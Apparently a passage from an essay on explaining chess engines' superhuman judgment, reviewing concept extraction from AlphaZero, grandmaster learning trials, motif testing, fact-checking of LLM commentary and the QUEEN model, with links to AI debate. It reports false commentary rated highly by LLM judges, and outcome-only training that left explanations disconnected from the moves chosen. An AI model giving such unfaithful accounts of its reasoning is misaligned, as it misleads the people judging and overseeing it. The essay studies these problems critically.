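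A list of zeros would also satisfy this, so the procedure has to exclude it. Suppose each line produced only three numbers, (2, 1, 5) for the chosen line and (1, 3, 5) for the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give 2 for the chosen line and 1 for the rejected one, so the first number might represent something AlphaZero's choice gains, such as more active pieces. If the choice instead avoids something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used several rejected lines for each position, so a direction is less likely to separate them from the chosen line by chance.

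They took their positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept only those in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a longer first version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also tested the procedure on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequality held in 99% of unseen cases for concepts describing which pieces are on the board, 92% for a collection of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish. Ten examples were often enough to find the direction for a piece.

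### Keeping what is new and teachable

Many of the directions found this way applied to only one position or represented something people already knew, so Schut and colleagues used two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers chose a student from the earlier versions of AlphaZero, taking the latest one that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it to copy the finished program's moves in some of those positions, then tested it on the rest. The same student learned much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. With a small set of good examples, it reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

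The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. In the main layer, the signals from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left about 1.7% of the original ones (0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017).

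A concept is "new" in this sense if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, judged by how AlphaZero's network represents both. Human players might therefore already know a "new" concept but seldom get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues concede that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, and that describing it in words will make it sound familiar.

### What four grandmasters learned

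Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

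| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this mix of gains and losses have a standard error of at least 0.3. The evidence for a real gain is therefore weaker than it appears.

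The study also lacked the control the researchers had used for the student network. No grandmaster studied random positions or ordinary puzzles instead, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The grandmasters may also have noticed that the solutions were usually surprising and started looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players at this level search for such moves anyway. They call the result a proof of concept.

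One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which brings a bishop towards the centre. AlphaZero preferred 9.Bg5, although after 9...h6 it would move the bishop to e3 anyway. The detour makes Black push a pawn, which exposes Black's king. In AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop on the 13th and 14th moves and then stands better because of that weakness. Without the pawn's advance, White would be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

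The researchers wrote this explanation themselves. They warn that it may not capture the whole concept, and that it isn't obvious what the concept's examples have in common. So the grandmasters learned from examples rather than arguments. This matters for debate because Barnes and Christiano worried about judges who have no reason to trust an intuition based on examples they haven't seen. The study suggests that an expert can learn part of such an intuition from a handful of examples. A judge who plays much worse than a world champion would probably need many more, if examples helped at all.

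### Reasons that hold up in other positions

Press and Golubev tried to find reasons in words by comparing a good move with a weaker one. An explanation should name something that becomes true after the good move but not after the weaker one. They call this a motif, and they had language models write each motif as a short program that returns true or false for any position. The program reads the board directly, which settles whether the motif is present and leaves the question of whether it supports the verdict.

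A motif can fit the positions it came from by accident. In one example, Black had a pawn on d6 after White's best move but not after the alternative, which does little to explain why White stands better. To catch such motifs, the researchers tested them on continuations that the language model hadn't seen. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move gave an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns and the weaker move lost most or all of it. Stockfish 18 then continued play in several ways, which produced three kinds of position:

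- good positions, reached through the best move, with the advantage intact
- bad positions, reached through the weaker move
- near misses, in which the player started with the best move but later wasted the advantage

The language model saw four good and four bad positions. The researchers then tested its motifs on eight new good positions, eight new bad ones and eight near misses. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. Suppose a motif is true in seven of the good positions, false in six of the bad ones, and false in only two of the near misses. Its accuracies are 87.5%, 75% and 25%, so it scores 25%.

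When the researchers simply asked for motifs, eight language models averaged 7.9%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1%. One of its motifs required White's queen to be on d1 and Black's on a5, but the queens were also on those squares in every near miss.

The researchers' own method, BinProp, first collects generally useful motifs. A language model proposes one motif at a time, and a program tests it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. The program keeps a motif if the difference exceeds one point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one. The collection is complete after 100 proposals. To explain a particular move, the program multiplies each motif's general difference by how well the motif fits the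 good and bad positions for that move, and picks those with the highest products. A language model then puts them into ordinary English.

With BinProp, the average score rose to 23.5%, and Fable 5's rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight. Most collections contained familiar ideas such as extra material or a pair of bishops. Less obvious motifs included one from Claude Opus 5 for positions in which the opponent's pieces have to stay back to stop dangerous pawns, and one from GLM-5.2 that counted material only in a central block of squares.

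These scores are low in absolute terms. A program that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35%, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies, each based on eight tosses. An irrelevant motif usually does worse than a coin because it gives the same answer for all three kinds of position, which makes its lowest accuracy zero. The score can therefore show that one motif is better than another, but a score of 30% doesn't mean the motif explains much of the advantage.

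There is some evidence that the score measures something useful. The researchers built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and had them choose between continuations. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players, who preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses. The 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so there may have been no real preference. Two players who saw the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, which suggests that even experts find it hard to say which reasons are good.

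### Checking commentary claim by claim

Most language models explain chess in free text, which can be fluent and still contain false statements about the board. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a commentary in which two of the three main claims were wrong, but another language model, acting as judge, rated it 4.9 out of 5. The paper also collected 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable statements were false, and the same kind of judge gave 39.8% of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

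Their own test, ACT-Eval, divides a commentary into claims and each claim into statements that a program can check. One commentary claimed that Qe4 brings the queen to the centre, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The queen did reach the centre, but it didn't attack b4, and a pawn blocked the file. The language model GPT-5.4 chose the right checks from more than 15 tools, including Stockfish, and interpreted the results. It also counted how many ideas from expert annotations appeared in the commentary.

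The researchers tested language models on 325 moves, 125 of which had expert annotations. The models wrote commentary once from their own knowledge and once with access to the chess tools.

| Model | False statements, no tools | False statements, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
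| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

Tools helped most with simple facts, such as where the pieces stand and which moves are legal. The remaining errors were mainly tactical, such as overlooking a defence. GPT-5.4 with tools got 9.2% of individual statements wrong, but one false part makes a whole claim false, so only 59.4% of its full claims were correct.

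The tools made the models' verdicts much more accurate. Of 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, but its score implies that only five of these were. With tools, it called 43 moves bad, including all 41. As Hebbar and colleagues point out, this mainly shows that a language model can repeat the engine's verdict. GPT-5.4's coverage of expert ideas didn't improve, so in this case it judged moves more accurately without understanding the reasons better.

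Four chess players checked a sample of 50 claims. Each agreed with 83% to 94% of ACT-Eval's "false" labels but only 14% to 57% of its "true" labels, so the real error rates are probably higher than those in the table.

ACT-Eval measures whether claims are true, not whether together they make a good argument for the verdict. It also excludes purely strategic claims that no tool can check, so the claims that depend most on intuition are the most likely to be left out. For example, it includes "The bishop attacks b4" but may exclude "Black's knight is worth more than White's extra material."

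### Training models to give better reasons

Another approach is to reward a model for correct explanations instead of checking them afterwards. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first used 10,000 written examples to teach two small language models a fixed format. The model compares several candidate moves, notes captures and checks, estimates the chance of winning after each candidate, predicts how the game might continue, and then chooses a move.

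The researchers next trained the models on chess puzzles in two ways. They rewarded one version only for the quality of its final move. They rewarded the other for its final move and for each intermediate claim that agreed with the rules or with Stockfish, giving more weight to the kinds of claim that were hardest for the model.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in winning chances | Chosen move is the one it rated highest |
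|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, examples only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for the move | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

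When training rewarded only the choice of move, both models became much better at choosing moves and worse at explaining them. The second model's estimates were off by 73 percentage points on average, although a model that always answered 50% could never be off by more than 50. In more than two thirds of positions, it chose a different move from the one it had just rated highest. Rewarding the claims as well fixed this without reducing accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in school mathematics problems. Their results suggest that debate training could cause the same problem, because it also rewards an outcome, the judge's decision.

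This study measures whether claims are true and, through the last column, whether they support the chosen move. It tests support only narrowly, because a model passes if it writes the highest number next to the move it picks, whatever the number is based on. Even after the better training, predicted continuations matched only 36% to 38% of the moves in the engine's principal variation. Both models were rated about 1700, so neither had superhuman judgment to explain.

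Bhaskar and colleagues built a much stronger player that also explains its moves. Their model, QUEEN, connects Leela's BT5 network to a small language model that can read the network's internal signals as it writes. They first trained it to answer questions about those signals, such as which pieces stand on a file or what could give check after a series of moves. It then learned the form of an explanation from about 15,000 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They removed examples with illegal moves or mistakes.

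The main training resembles the minimax rule, but with text instead of numbers:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It writes a separate explanation of the position after each move.
3. Another language model combines these into a new explanation of the original position, including why the alternatives are worse.
4. If the new explanation recommends a worse line than the old one, according to Stockfish, the researchers discard it. They train the model on the rest and start again.

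After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697 on Lichess's scale. On the same scale, the median grandmaster has 2730 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. Each estimate comes from only 32 games, and the rating fell by about 100 points in one round, so small differences mean little. On 1,000 positions from human games, 97.1% of QUEEN's recommended moves and 66.6% of its full lines were free of mistakes.

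The prose improved less. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations. A judge may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept the weakness. They explain that if QUEEN describes a threat that doesn't exist, the description can survive when the explanations are combined, because Stockfish checks the moves but not the descriptions. QUEEN also plays worse than the Leela network it reads. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of expressing the network's knowledge in language, so some of that knowledge seems to be lost.

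### Whether the reasons are the engine's own

An explanation can be true and well supported but unrelated to how the engine reached its verdict. Press and Golubev say they don't measure whether the two are related. BinProp needs only Stockfish's evaluations and doesn't use the internals of its network.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's preferred move and makes up a reason afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's 53.8% of the time. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show that the written reasons determined QUEEN's choice. QUEEN might still choose a move first and write the reasons later. And when QUEEN chooses a different move from Leela's, its explanation isn't an account of why Leela chose its move.

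To find out why an engine chooses a move, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens. Schut and colleagues amplified the directions for human-labelled concepts in AlphaZero's network, and its moves then fit those concepts better, so these directions do influence play. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2024 study of Leela by Jenner and colleagues, in which signals about future moves influenced the network's current choice. The researchers could also read the best move two turns ahead from the network. Part of what looks like pure intuition may therefore be a kind of calculation inside the network, which a line of moves could partly explain.

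But reading an engine's signals doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Press and Golubev tested an earlier method that detects 21 human concepts in Leela's network and passes the five most relevant to a language model, which then writes a commentary. When Fable 5 wrote the commentaries, their ideas scored 5.1% in the test, against 29.6% for BinProp. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because another step had to translate the commentary into programs, and a failed translation scored zero. But the result fits the fortress example, where the engine's likely reason is a poor argument.

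### When the engine is also the standard

Nearly all of these methods assume that the engine is right. Schut and colleagues counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so their grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero more often and would have scored just as well by learning its mistakes. Press and Golubev used Stockfish to sort positions into good and bad. Kim and colleagues rewarded estimates that were close to Stockfish's, and Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to choose their training examples. Hebbar and colleagues discarded expert annotations that contradicted the engine. They would have discarded a grandmaster's correct comment that a position was a fortress if Stockfish had evaluated it as a win.

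Any error in the engine can then carry over into the explanation. Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to Go, using KataGo to evaluate the positions. Suppose some of those positions contained the large rings of stones that KataGo misjudges. BinProp would have treated lost positions as won and looked for motifs that fit those wrong evaluations. The motifs could also have fit unseen continuations well, because KataGo would have misjudged those too.

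The rules of chess can settle some claims without the engine, such as whether a piece attacks a square, and tablebases can settle others, but neither can settle who stands better in a middlegame. Two debaters could each propose motifs for their side and have a program test them on new continuations, which would be quick and fair to both. But Stockfish would still have to judge which continuations were good, so a debate about whether to believe its evaluation would depend on more of its evaluations.
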